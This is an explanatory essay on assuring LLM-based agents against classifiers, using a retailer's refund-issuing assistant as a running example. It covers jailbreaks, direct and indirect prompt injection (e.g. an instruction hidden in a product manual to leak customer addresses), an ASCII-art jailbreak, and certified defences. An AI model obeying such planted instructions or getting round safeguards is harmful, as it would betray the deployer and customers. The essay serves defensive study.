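# Assuring generative AI models that accept open-ended input and depend on third parties

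## What assurance asks of a classifier and of a generative model

Assurance is the process of justifying a claim that a system will not fail in a stated way more often than a stated rate. Engineers developed it for trains, aircraft and other systems whose failures kill people, and later extended it to software. Machine learning makes assurance harder because engineers train a program on examples instead of writing rules that a reviewer could check. The simplest machine learning models to assure are classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. Many companies now build instead on generative models, which produce free-form text, images or actions, and especially on large language models (LLMs), which produce text. Most of these companies did not make the model they use.

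Suppose an online retailer runs two systems on the same inbox. One is a spam filter, a classifier the retailer's engineers trained on emails that staff had labelled as spam or genuine. The other is a customer-service assistant, which reads the same emails, searches company documents, writes replies and can issue refunds. It runs on an LLM that another company owns and hosts. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that builds an application on someone else's model and is responsible for that application. A supplier is any outside party that provides the model, its training data, its hosting or a component it needs. What would the retailer have to show before vouching for each system?

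### Claims, evidence and argument

Assurance usually produces an assurance case, an organised argument that links a top claim to subclaims and each subclaim to evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this scheme to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out false. Evidence is something a reviewer can examine, such as a test record. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim true. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that the international standard on assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, also requires the assumptions to be explicit and the whole case to be auditable.

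For the spam filter, the top claim might be that it diverts no more than one genuine customer email in a thousand. The retailer's engineers set aside some labelled emails, run the filter on them and count the mistakes. That count supports the claim only if three subclaims hold: staff labelled the test emails correctly, the test emails resemble the mail that arrives today, and the program on the mail server is the one the engineers tested. Each subclaim needs its own evidence, and the second will become less accurate as the mail changes.

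*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the version of the method that Bloomfield and Rushby advocate, requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation as well as support the claim. Suppose the claim is that customers cannot talk the assistant into forbidden refunds, and its starting probability is 50%. A hundred polite test emails would probably give a clean result whether or not the claim is true. If the chance of a clean result is 99% when the claim is true and 97% when it is false (all figures here are invented), a clean result raises the claim's probability to about 50.5%. A determined attack that fails is much stronger evidence. If the chance that the attack fails is 90% when the claim is true and 20% when it is false, its failure raises the probability from 50% to about 82%. The manifesto also requires a record of defeaters (specific doubts about a claim, a piece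 of evidence or a step in the argument) and the answer to each.

A system's failure rate, such as one in a thousand, is easy to confuse with confidence in the case made for the system, such as being 95% sure that the rate is below one in a thousand. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) assigns a probability of the second kind to a top claim in a case arguing that a model cannot assist cyber misuse. The figure is meant to help a developer find the most worrying doubts and decide when to stop working. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's warning that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats the number as a substitute for reading the argument.

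Every top claim also has a limited scope. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, words its standard top claim to cover a system only "while operating within its defined scope". The filter's scope can be stated in one line, since it gives incoming email one of two labels. The assistant's scope is much harder to write down because customers decide what to ask it.

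*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a dependability perspective, which requires the people who build and evaluate a critical system to have a near-complete understanding of how it works, what its hazards are and how the design removes or reduces them. The spam filter fails this standard too, because a training procedure set its internal numbers and no feasible test covers more than a fraction of the emails it could receive. The paper contrasts this with a trustworthiness perspective, on which testing, analysis and restriction can provide some assurance for a learned component. The retailer's one-in-a-thousand claim has only this weaker kind of support, which the retailer can accept because a misfiled email does little harm. The classifier is therefore a baseline with known weaknesses, and the useful comparison is how much weaker the case for the assistant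 is.

### From an email to a label

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, explain classification through its simplest common method, logistic regression. The program first turns a text into a list of numbers, the features $x$: how often certain words occur, for instance, or how long the text is. Training has given each feature a weight $w$. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products and a constant $b$. It then converts the total into a probability:

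$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the probability exceeds 0.5, the label is "yes". In the textbook's worked example, the program classifies a film review as positive or negative. The review's three positive words each add 2.5 to $z$, and its two negative words each subtract 5. With four further features and the constant, $z$ is 0.833 and the probability is 0.70, so the label is "positive". A spam filter can use the same calculation with other features. Its engineers supply correctly labelled emails, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

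The limits on what the filter can do matter far more for assurance than this arithmetic does. The filter has only two possible outputs, and it always gives the same email the same label unless someone changes the weights. A person can usually tell from reading an email which label was right, so it makes sense to count the filter's mistakes.

### From a prompt to a reply

A language model takes the text so far, its context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. After "all", the probability of "the" is 0.77, so the chance of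 getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34%. For a reply of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ to a prompt $c$, the rule is

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loop stops when the model produces a special end token. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a token other than the most probable one.

As Jurafsky and Martin point out, each step of generation is itself a classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. But the model repeats this step for every token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{250}$ possible replies of fifty tokens. Many would be acceptable answers to a given complaint and vastly more would not, and nobody can list either group. Because the model samples its tokens, the same email can also get a good reply on one run and a bad one on the next, so a single successful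 trial does not show that the model will always answer even that email well.

Deployers steer an LLM mostly by adding text to its input. A system prompt is an opening instruction that the software places before the user's message without displaying it. A retailer's system prompt might read, "You handle customer service for this shop; refund only unopened goods." In retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents and copies relevant passages into the context. The model receives all this text as one long sequence of tokens, where only position and marker tokens distinguish the retailer's instructions and documents from a stranger's email. An email can therefore carry prompt injection, which means instructions planted in text the model reads that make it act against the intent of its user or deployer.

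Tools let a model's output trigger actions. The designer defines commands, such as a search or a refund, that the model can write in its output. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An LLM with tools is an agent. Jurafsky and Martin stress that this is a small technical step, because actions are simply added to the tokens the model can generate. It is a large step for the retailer, however, because a badly chosen token can now cause the software to spend money.

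None of this changes the model's weights, which are set by training. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into four stages: predicting the next token in very large amounts of web text, practising on instructions with sample responses, adjusting towards responses that people or other models prefer, and practising on problems with checkable answers. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Prompts can now replace some fine-tuning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe prompts that put hundreds of worked examples before the real question, doing work that previously required access to the model's training environment.

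What a deployer can inspect depends on who holds the model's weights. A deployer can only query a hosted model over a network, whereas anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Downloading fixes the exact version of the model and allows experiments on its internals, but it does not make the model intelligible. The open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from over 15 trillion tokens, and having the parameters does not let anyone see the training data.

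### Who supplies what

The retailer's two systems break down as follows.

| Part | Spam filter | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The retailer's own emails, with staff labels; fully open to inspection | The LLM supplier and its sources; visible only as far as the supplier publishes it |
| Model weights | The retailer's engineers; full access | The LLM supplier; queries and replies only |
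| Software libraries | Outside maintainers; code open to inspection if the licence allows | Outside maintainers on the retailer's side; unknown on the supplier's side |
| Hosting | The retailer's own servers | The LLM supplier, or a cloud company it rents from; contract terms only |
| Instructions and documents | None | The retailer; full access |
| Actions | Moving a message to a folder | The retailer's refund program; full access to code and logs |
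| Incoming email | Anyone | Anyone |

The retailer controls the assistant's prompt, its documents and the program that pays out money, but the hosted LLM that determines how these are used is hidden from it. Switching to an open-weight LLM would bring the weights and hosting in-house, but the retailer still would not have chosen the training data. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this limit applies to every application built on a pre-trained LLM.

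In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025) describe Google's own practice and name four things to assure: training data, models, the AI software supply chain and product integrations. Google can inspect all four for models it makes, but the retailer can inspect only the integration and part of the supply chain. In other industries, manufacturers address this problem by having each supplier write an assurance case for its component, then building their own case on top. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* proposes the same approach for AI. It depends on suppliers writing such cases and letting buyers see them.

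### Two differences to test

The assistant takes open-ended input and depends on suppliers whom the retailer cannot inspect. Both features distinguish it from the filter less sharply than they seem to.

Input is open-ended when nobody has fixed in advance a set of permitted inputs, an expected distribution of use or a known correct answer. The spam filter has no set of permitted inputs, since anyone can email anything, and spammers rewrite their messages to get past it. But last year's mail is a rough guide to this year's, and nearly every message has a correct answer. The assistant reads the same inbox, so it starts with the same rough guide, though the prospect of a refund gives people new reasons to write. It usually has no known correct answer, and an email can now act as an instruction. The filter already faced hostile input, so how much do these changes reduce the assurance we can get?

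Earlier systems also relied on opaque suppliers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that builders of critical systems have long had to deal with bought-in software of uncertain pedigree, and the filter runs on third-party libraries. Does a hosted LLM pose the same problem on a larger scale, or a different problem that existing remedies don't address?

Testing mixed cases helps to separate the effects of an open-ended task from those of an opaque supplier. The retailer could keep the hosted LLM but restrict its answers to "spam" or "genuine". Or it could keep the open-ended task but run the full assistant on an open-weight model, which is less opaque. If a weakness appears in only one of these arrangements, the retailer can tell which difference causes it.

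In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) place systems on a continuum from those that use AI only for perception to those that are little more than a generic LLM with prompts and tools. They list customer relationship management among the uses at the LLM end. They argue that correctness there is hard to specify and check, so engineers should pursue the safe use of AI instead of trying to make the model itself safe. They also argue that aligning opaque models is intractable, but their two-page position paper offers no experimental evidence for this. Their practical advice is more convincing, because a deployer without access to the weights can do little about the model but quite a lot about its use. Some of the assistant's behaviour is also easier to specify than its place on the continuum suggests. Ordinary code can check a refund against company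 policy, even though nobody can define the perfect apology.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions, once a threat model has stated what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what counts as success:

- Mathematical proof: does a property hold for every input in a precisely defined set?
- Statistical testing: how often does the system fail on inputs like those it will meet in ordinary use?
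- Attack experiments, including classifier attacks that researchers have retried on generative models: can someone who is trying make the system fail, and with how much effort?
- Outside tests of a supplier's model: what can a buyer learn from queries alone?
- Incident and vulnerability records: what has gone wrong in service, in the model or in the software around it?
- Suppliers' disclosures and buyers' reports: what do deployers learn about the parts they cannot examine?
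- Tests of the limits around a model, such as a cap on refunds: how much harm can follow when the model does fail?

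## How threat models differ

Researchers who attack image classifiers have used much the same threat model for more than a decade. The attacker slightly alters a picture that the model labels correctly, and succeeds if the model then labels it incorrectly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. An attacker who emails the retailer's assistant has far more freedom, and what counts as success is less clear. The difference is easiest to see when both security claims are written as formulas.

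### The two claims

Call the classifier $f$, so that $f(x)$ is the label it gives to an input $x$. The usual claim is

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon: \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

Here $x$ is one input, such as a photograph of a cat, and $x'$ is any altered version of it. The distance $d(x, x')$ measures the size of the alteration, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest alteration the claim covers. A common rule lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The claim applies only to that one photograph, so to describe a whole classifier, researchers check every picture in a test set and report the share for which the claim holds and the label is right.

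For a generative model the claim is

$$\text{for every } x \in V^*: \quad \Pr_{r \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[\, r \in F \,] < \delta$$

$V$ is the vocabulary of tokens, and $V^*$ is the set of all texts, of any length, made from those tokens. Given an input $x$, the model assigns probabilities to all possible replies. $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is this distribution, and $r$ is one reply drawn from it. $F$ is the set of forbidden replies, and $\delta$ is the highest probability of a forbidden reply that the deployer will tolerate. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) also treats an LLM as a function from texts to probability distributions over responses.

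The limit $\delta$ applies to each draw, so a limit that seems strict for one customer is loose against an attacker who uses a script to draw many times. If $\delta$ is one in a thousand, the probability of at least one forbidden reply in a thousand attempts can be as high as $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

A useless system can satisfy either claim. A filter that marks every email as genuine never changes its label, and an assistant that refuses every request never writes anything forbidden. Each claim therefore needs to be paired with one about usefulness. The filter's usefulness is measured by its accuracy on labelled emails, but no fixed test covers everything customers might ask the assistant to do.

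### Size is not the difference

The number of possible prompts does not explain why the second claim is harder, because both systems have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 settings, which gives $256^{3072}$ or about $10^{7398}$ possible images. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has far fewer possible values, at $10^{5000}$. A prompt needs about 1,480 tokens to match this small image, and roughly 72,500 tokens to match an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about $10^{362{,}500}$ possible values. Even if each colour value in a single small image can change by at most 8 steps in either direction, there are up to $17^{3072}$ or about $10^{3780}$ possible images.

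The image researcher has three advantages unrelated to size. The most important is that small changes to an image leave the right answer the same. All $10^{3780}$ variants of the cat photograph still show a cat. With text, a tiny edit can reverse the right answer, as when "unopened" becomes "opened" in a refund request, while a complete rewrite of the email may leave the answer unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an attack that replaced a forbidden word with a drawing of it made from keyboard characters. The chatbot refused the prompt containing the plain word but answered the one containing the drawing, although both meant the same thing.

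The image researcher also knows the distribution of use, because the test pictures come from a fixed collection. Finally, the researcher has a formal test for failure, since a program can check whether two labels are equal, whereas no program can check in the same way whether a reply is harmful.

The spam filter has only some of these advantages, namely the formal test and a rough distribution of use from last year's mail. But a spammer doesn't need to stay close to any earlier email, as long as the message still sells the product. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords), in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing the smallest effective change, so the $\varepsilon$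 claim describes them less well than it describes a convenient research problem.

A doctoral thesis on LLM robustness shows how much still depends on small changes. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, considers a rule $h$ that always turns the same input into the same decision, and proves that

$$V(h) \le 1 - R(h)$$

where $V(h)$ is the rule's vulnerability to attacks that make small changes to the input, and $R(h)$ is the expected probability that it keeps its decision under such changes. For other attacks Maloyan offers only a model fitted to experimental results. The retailer might use the bound if it restricted its hosted LLM to answering "spam" or "genuine", with the sampling switched off. It could not use it for an assistant that writes letters.

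### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problems in LLM attack and defence research are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier classifier problems. They rely on case studies and report no new experiments, though Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions.

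The first difficulty is defining a successful attack, because "harmful" has no formal meaning. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of tests that count copying a copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it. A poor score then reflects a design choice and provides little evidence of how well the model resists attack.

It is also unclear which attacks a threat model should allow. The limit $\varepsilon$ exists because whether an image classifier makes an error depends on its input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog and gets the label "dog", the label is correct. A harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt was, so researchers have no comparable reason to restrict the prompt. But without a restriction, an attacker can paste in a forbidden text and ask the model to repeat it. Repeating the text breaks the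 $\delta$ claim as written, even though the attacker learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed standard for excluding such prompts.

Problems are harder to solve for language models than for image classifiers, partly because strong attacks are harder to find. Against an image classifier, a researcher with the weights can calculate how the error responds to each colour value, then adjust every value slightly to increase the error. Text tokens can't be adjusted slightly, because there is nothing halfway between "refund" and "return". Researchers also have no formula for harm, so they often maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply starts with "Sure, I can help you with that". Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random, and say that people still find better attacks than programs do. The evidence they cite for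 the human advantage dates from 2024, and automated attacks may have improved since.

Defenders have the same problem. They can train a classifier against the most damaging small input changes that a program finds, and certified defences can sometimes rule out all such attacks, but both methods need a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. LLM developers mostly train against attacks they already know. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would then leave the model open to attack.

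Evaluation is harder because researchers often need a judge model to decide whether a reply is harmful, and because suppliers may update hosted models without announcing it. The model a retailer tested in March may differ from the one answering its customers in May.

A check that used to expose bad experiments on image classifiers also doesn't work for LLMs. Schwinn and colleagues explain that an attacker who can change an image without limit should always beat a classifier, by substituting another picture. If a defence survived even that, the researchers knew that their test was broken. Against an LLM, even an unlimited attack can fail through lack of effort or skill, so a failed attack provides weaker evidence. In the earlier invented example, a failed attack raised the probability of a claim from 50% to 82%, assuming the attack would fail only 20% of the time if the claim were false. If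 a weak attack would fail 70% of the time when the claim is false, the probability rises only to 56%.

These difficulties affect some attacks more than others. Rando and colleagues list seven of them and mark which apply in each of six research areas. All seven apply to data poisoning, six to jailbreaks, six to prompt injection, and only three to membership inference (working out whether a model was trained on a particular item). Their case is weakest where an attacker wants the model to take an action. They mark prompt injection as hard to define, but concede that its goal is often clear, such as sending an unauthorised email. The retailer, for example, can check its payment records to see whether a forbidden refund went out.

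### Four opposing views

Rando and colleagues also present four opposing views. One is that LLMs should be easier to secure than image classifiers. A classifier must label guacamole as guacamole and never give a cat that label, so it has to be right about each picture. An LLM only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt. This does simplify the problem, because the set of forbidden outputs $F$ does not depend on the prompt $x$, and a defender could in principle screen replies without understanding the prompts. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be phrased in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Splitting is the stronger objection, because it may leave no single reply in $F$.

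This view helps the retailer more with some failures than with others. The retailer can forbid explosives instructions everywhere, because no customer needs them from a shop, but it has no exact test for them. It can't sensibly ban refunds, since a refund of £80 may be right for one customer and wrong for another. Refunds are still easier to assure, because ordinary code can check them.

Defenders of the field might also say that the problems only look harder because researchers have stopped studying simplified versions. Small changes to images were always a stand-in for real attacks, and researchers could set similar limits for prompts, such as allowing an attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues do not really rebut this view, and they recommend such narrow problems for work that aims at scientific understanding. If this view is right, part of the classifier's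 apparent lead over the assistant exists because its problem was easier, though even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

Others argue that developers can leave the model imperfect and add safeguards around it until failures become rare. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but object that complicated or secret safeguards prevent outsiders from testing them properly. This objection is strong against a supplier's hidden filters but has little force against a refund limit that the retailer wrote and can test.

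The remaining view is that progress is already visible, because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues answer that average resistance has improved but resistance to the worst attack has barely changed. Only the worst case counts towards the $\delta$ claim, because the claim covers every input. Still, the paper's full title denies that the field is making any progress, which goes too far for a deployer like the retailer. Someone after an £80 refund will not work for a month on an attack, and Vassilev and colleagues note that testing before release can make attacks take more effort than would-be attackers are willing or able to put in.

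### What attackers want

The NIST report has separate halves for predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and generative AI. The generative half is fairly new. Cisco, whose staff helped write the report, says the previous edition focused on predictive AI and gave generative attacks a preliminary treatment. The predictive half groups attacks under three goals, and the generative half adds a fourth, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used.

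| Attacker's goal | Spam filter | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown: stop others using the system | Corrupt the training mail until the filter blocks genuine messages | Plant an instruction that sends the assistant into a long loop |
| Integrity violation: make the system do its job wrongly | Get spam labelled as genuine | Obtain a refund that company policy forbids |
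| Privacy compromise: obtain restricted information | Find out whether a particular email was in the training data | Extract another customer's address or the system prompt |
| Misuse enablement: get round limits on use | None | Have the assistant write a phishing email |

The filter can only output one of two labels, so there is nothing to misuse. The retailer's assistant runs on a model that can write almost anything, so people could misuse abilities that the retailer's customers don't need.

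The taxonomy leaves out errors that nobody provoked, as well as ordinary attacks on the computers that run the model. The retailer's assurance case should also cover these errors, such as the assistant misquoting the refund policy to an honest customer. The taxonomy does not include how often each attack succeeds.

### What attackers can see

Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. An attacker with the full weights can calculate how to change an input. One who sees output probabilities can try variations and learn from how the probabilities change. One who sees only the final label or text has less to work with, but that is often enough against a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-only attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

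A spammer may not even see the label, since the filter does not return it to the sender. Schwinn and colleagues call this no-box access. The spammer can still build a similar filter and find emails that get past it, which may also get past the real one. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used such a substitute model to evade Proofpoint's commercial email protection system.

Customers who email the assistant see the text of its replies, so an attacker can query the model by email. The retailer sees the same text, its own prompt and logs, and the output probabilities if the supplier offers them. It can therefore see little more of a hosted model than an attacker can. With an open-weight model, the retailer and the attacker both have the full weights, and attacks developed on such a model sometimes work on hosted models too.

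Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Rando and colleagues treat retraining as part of the much wider freedom that attackers on LLMs have, but whether it matters to a deployer depends on the attacker's goal. A retrained private copy will write harmful text for someone who wants it, but it does not directly help someone who wants a refund from a retailer's assistant, because the retailer's model is unchanged.

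### Where attackers can get in

Besides going through the surrounding software, attackers have two main ways to target the spam filter. They can send it an email, or they can send emails now that will end up in next year's training data. Staff label those training emails, which limits what a spammer can do with them. The predictive AI half of NIST's report uses the term "label limit" for cases where the attacker supplies training examples but does not choose their labels.

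Attackers can reach the assistant through the same inbox and through several other sources. *Generative AI Security* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2024) lists the web pages, demonstrations and user feedback that suppliers train on, and the documents and website responses that applications read while running. The retailer's assistant might read a manufacturer's product manual or a courier's tracking page, and anyone who can edit those texts can change the model's input.

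Only the generative half of NIST's taxonomy lists resource control, the ability to modify documents, web pages or other resources that a model ingests at runtime. Both halves list control of training data, control of the model and the ability to send queries. Only the predictive half lists control of source code, but the generative half includes a warning that AI systems inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software supply chains.

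### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak and a prompt injection can use the same words, but they differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, a user attacks the developer's restrictions and gets the model to produce output that the developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, anyone whose text the model reads can attack the application's user or deployer. Zhu and colleagues compare jailbreaking to removing the manufacturer's restrictions from a smartphone, and prompt injection to an old attack on databases in which a program treats a stranger's data as part of a command.

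A customer who persuades the assistant to write malware has jailbroken the supplier's model, and the people harmed may have no connection with the retailer. A customer whose email tells the assistant to ignore the refund policy is attacking the retailer through prompt injection. A dishonest seller might also use prompt injection to target a customer, by hiding an instruction in a product manual that tells the assistant to send the seller the address of the next customer who asks about the product.

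Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks slightly differently, separating direct prompt injection, in which the system's main user is the attacker, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party tampers with something the model reads. The customer's email about refunds would be direct injection, and the seller's manual would be indirect. They also note that attackers can use jailbreak techniques inside an indirect injection, so a defence against one kind of attack may help against the other.

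The distinction affects whose evidence is relevant to the retailer's assurance case. A supplier can train a model to refuse malware requests from anyone, and can test whether it does, but it cannot know that this shop refunds only unopened goods. Zhu and colleagues argue that suppliers cannot realistically anticipate the security needs of each application, so developers must take responsibility for their own. Even from excellent results in a supplier's jailbreak tests, the retailer would learn little about whether an email could cause its assistant to issue a refund that the shop doesn't allow.

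## What can be proved

The security claims for the classifier and the generative model cover every input in a set too large to test in full, so only a mathematical proof could establish them outright. For image classifiers, researchers can prove a version of the claim for one image at a time. Randomized smoothing, their most widely applicable method, works on a classifier of any design without knowledge of its internals.

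### Smoothing a classifier with noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$. To label a picture $x$, the program adds random noise to every colour value, runs $f$ on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. $g$ then outputs the label that $f$ gave most often. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

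Suppose $f$ labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability $p_A$, and gives its next most common label with probability $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the label "cat" to every picture whose distance from $x$ is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

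The proof uses the fact that an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes of $f$ cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst $f$ for the defender separates the labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. With two labels and a shift of length $s$, this worst case lowers the probability of "cat" from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - s/\sigma)$. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as $s$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

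Take $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$:

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16$$

At worst, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.91, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to one half.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The process took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $g$ labelled 57% of the pictures correctly, but only 37% were both labelled correctly and certified to a radius of at least 1.

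### What a radius of 1.16 leaves out

A certified radius of 1.16 covers changing one colour value from 0 to 255, or a thousand values by 8 steps each. But attackers are usually allowed to change every colour value by up to 8 steps, which in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can add up to a distance of about 12.2, more than ten times the certified radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over such a picture, the certificate covers less than one step per value.

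Rotating or cropping the photograph slightly can also change it by more than 1.16, although a person would still see the same cat. The certificate proves only that the label is stable, so "cat" could still be wrong. It applies to $g$ and not to $f$, so if a company certifies $g$ and then deploys $f$ to save time, the certificate doesn't cover its product.

### Certificates for language models

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, an early method for LLMs that protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a filter by adding a string of meaningless tokens. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the incoming prompt in every way the threat model allows, runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker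 added no more tokens than the threat model allows, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the attack can succeed only if the filter would have missed that request without the added tokens.

The number of versions the filter must check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, the filter has to run 21 times. For a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, it has to run about 1,800 times. For 5 tokens scattered anywhere in that prompt, it has to run about 79 million times. The paper names running time as the method's main limitation and reports that checking more versions also causes more false alarms on safe prompts. The guarantee does not cover attackers who rephrase the request.

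Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a detector against an attacker who replaces tokens. The detector is an LLM with instructions to judge whether a prompt is harmful. In one version of their method, a program makes many copies of the prompt and hides each token with probability $\beta$. If the attacker has replaced $d$ tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability $\beta^d$, and it is then identical to a copy of the original prompt. So if the detector flags a share $p_A$ of the original's copies, it must flag at least

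$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

of the attacked prompt's copies.

With $\beta = 0.1$ and two replaced tokens, even a detector that flags every copy of the original is guaranteed to flag only 1% of the attacked copies. Chen and colleagues therefore have the system raise an alarm when the flagged share reaches 0.0046%. At that threshold, with GPT-4o as the detector, they certify the alarm against an average of 2.00 replaced tokens on 50 harmful requests, or 2.02 when the program substitutes random tokens instead of hiding them. Each certificate takes a million samples. In a further analysis with a 10% threshold, the average number of replaced tokens they could certify against fell to zero.

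Because the threshold is low, an innocent prompt gets through only if the detector flags fewer than 46 of every million copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but they point out that this does not provide an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. A retailer would need that estimate before using such a detector with its customers.

The radius is small partly because replacing a few tokens can remove a request's harmful meaning. By the researchers' own annotation, even a perfect judge could keep its verdict through an average of only 2.12 replacements. The certificate is therefore close to the best possible for short requests, but it falls further short on longer ones. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated maximum rose to 14.60 tokens, while the certificates stayed below 7.

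Chen and colleagues also certify an average of 6.41 replacements for a Llama-3-8B detector in a setting that imitates attacks at the end of a prompt. They leave the first ten tokens alone and randomise the rest of the prompt and some added padding. Randomising that region completely makes the radius infinite but the guarantee nearly useless, because nothing after the tenth token can then affect the verdict. None of their certificates covers inserted or deleted tokens, and all of them apply to the detector's verdict, not to the text that the protected LLM would write.

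Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, separate the fixed parts of an input from the part an attacker can alter, and train the model to cope with missing tokens. They report that the success rate of one family of attacks on Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. The 1.2% was measured against known attacks. Their certificate still covers only a limited number of changed tokens, whereas an attacker targeting the retailer's assistant can alter the entire email.

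### A model that no prompt filter can protect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a deployer can always build an efficient filter that blocks harmful prompts before they reach an LLM. They prove that the answer is no. Their deployer is in much the same position as the retailer, since it does not trust the LLM and can query it while building the filter but cannot look inside it. The main theorem has four premises:

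- Some prompts make the LLM produce harmful output.
- Innocent prompts vary a great deal, and the filter must let almost all of them through.
- The filter runs much faster than the LLM.
- Time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that anyone can set quickly but nobody can solve quickly.

Under these premises, for any source of innocent prompts, there is an LLM that an attacker can cause to produce harmful output using prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

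The puzzle used in the proof starts from a number $n$, the product of two secret primes. The solver takes another number, squares it $t$ times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by $n$. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that someone who doesn't know the primes has to do every step in order, and that extra computers don't help. The person who chose the primes can use them to find a shortcut. With the toy primes 3 and 11, squaring the number 2 a million times leaves the same remainder, 31, as squaring it four times.

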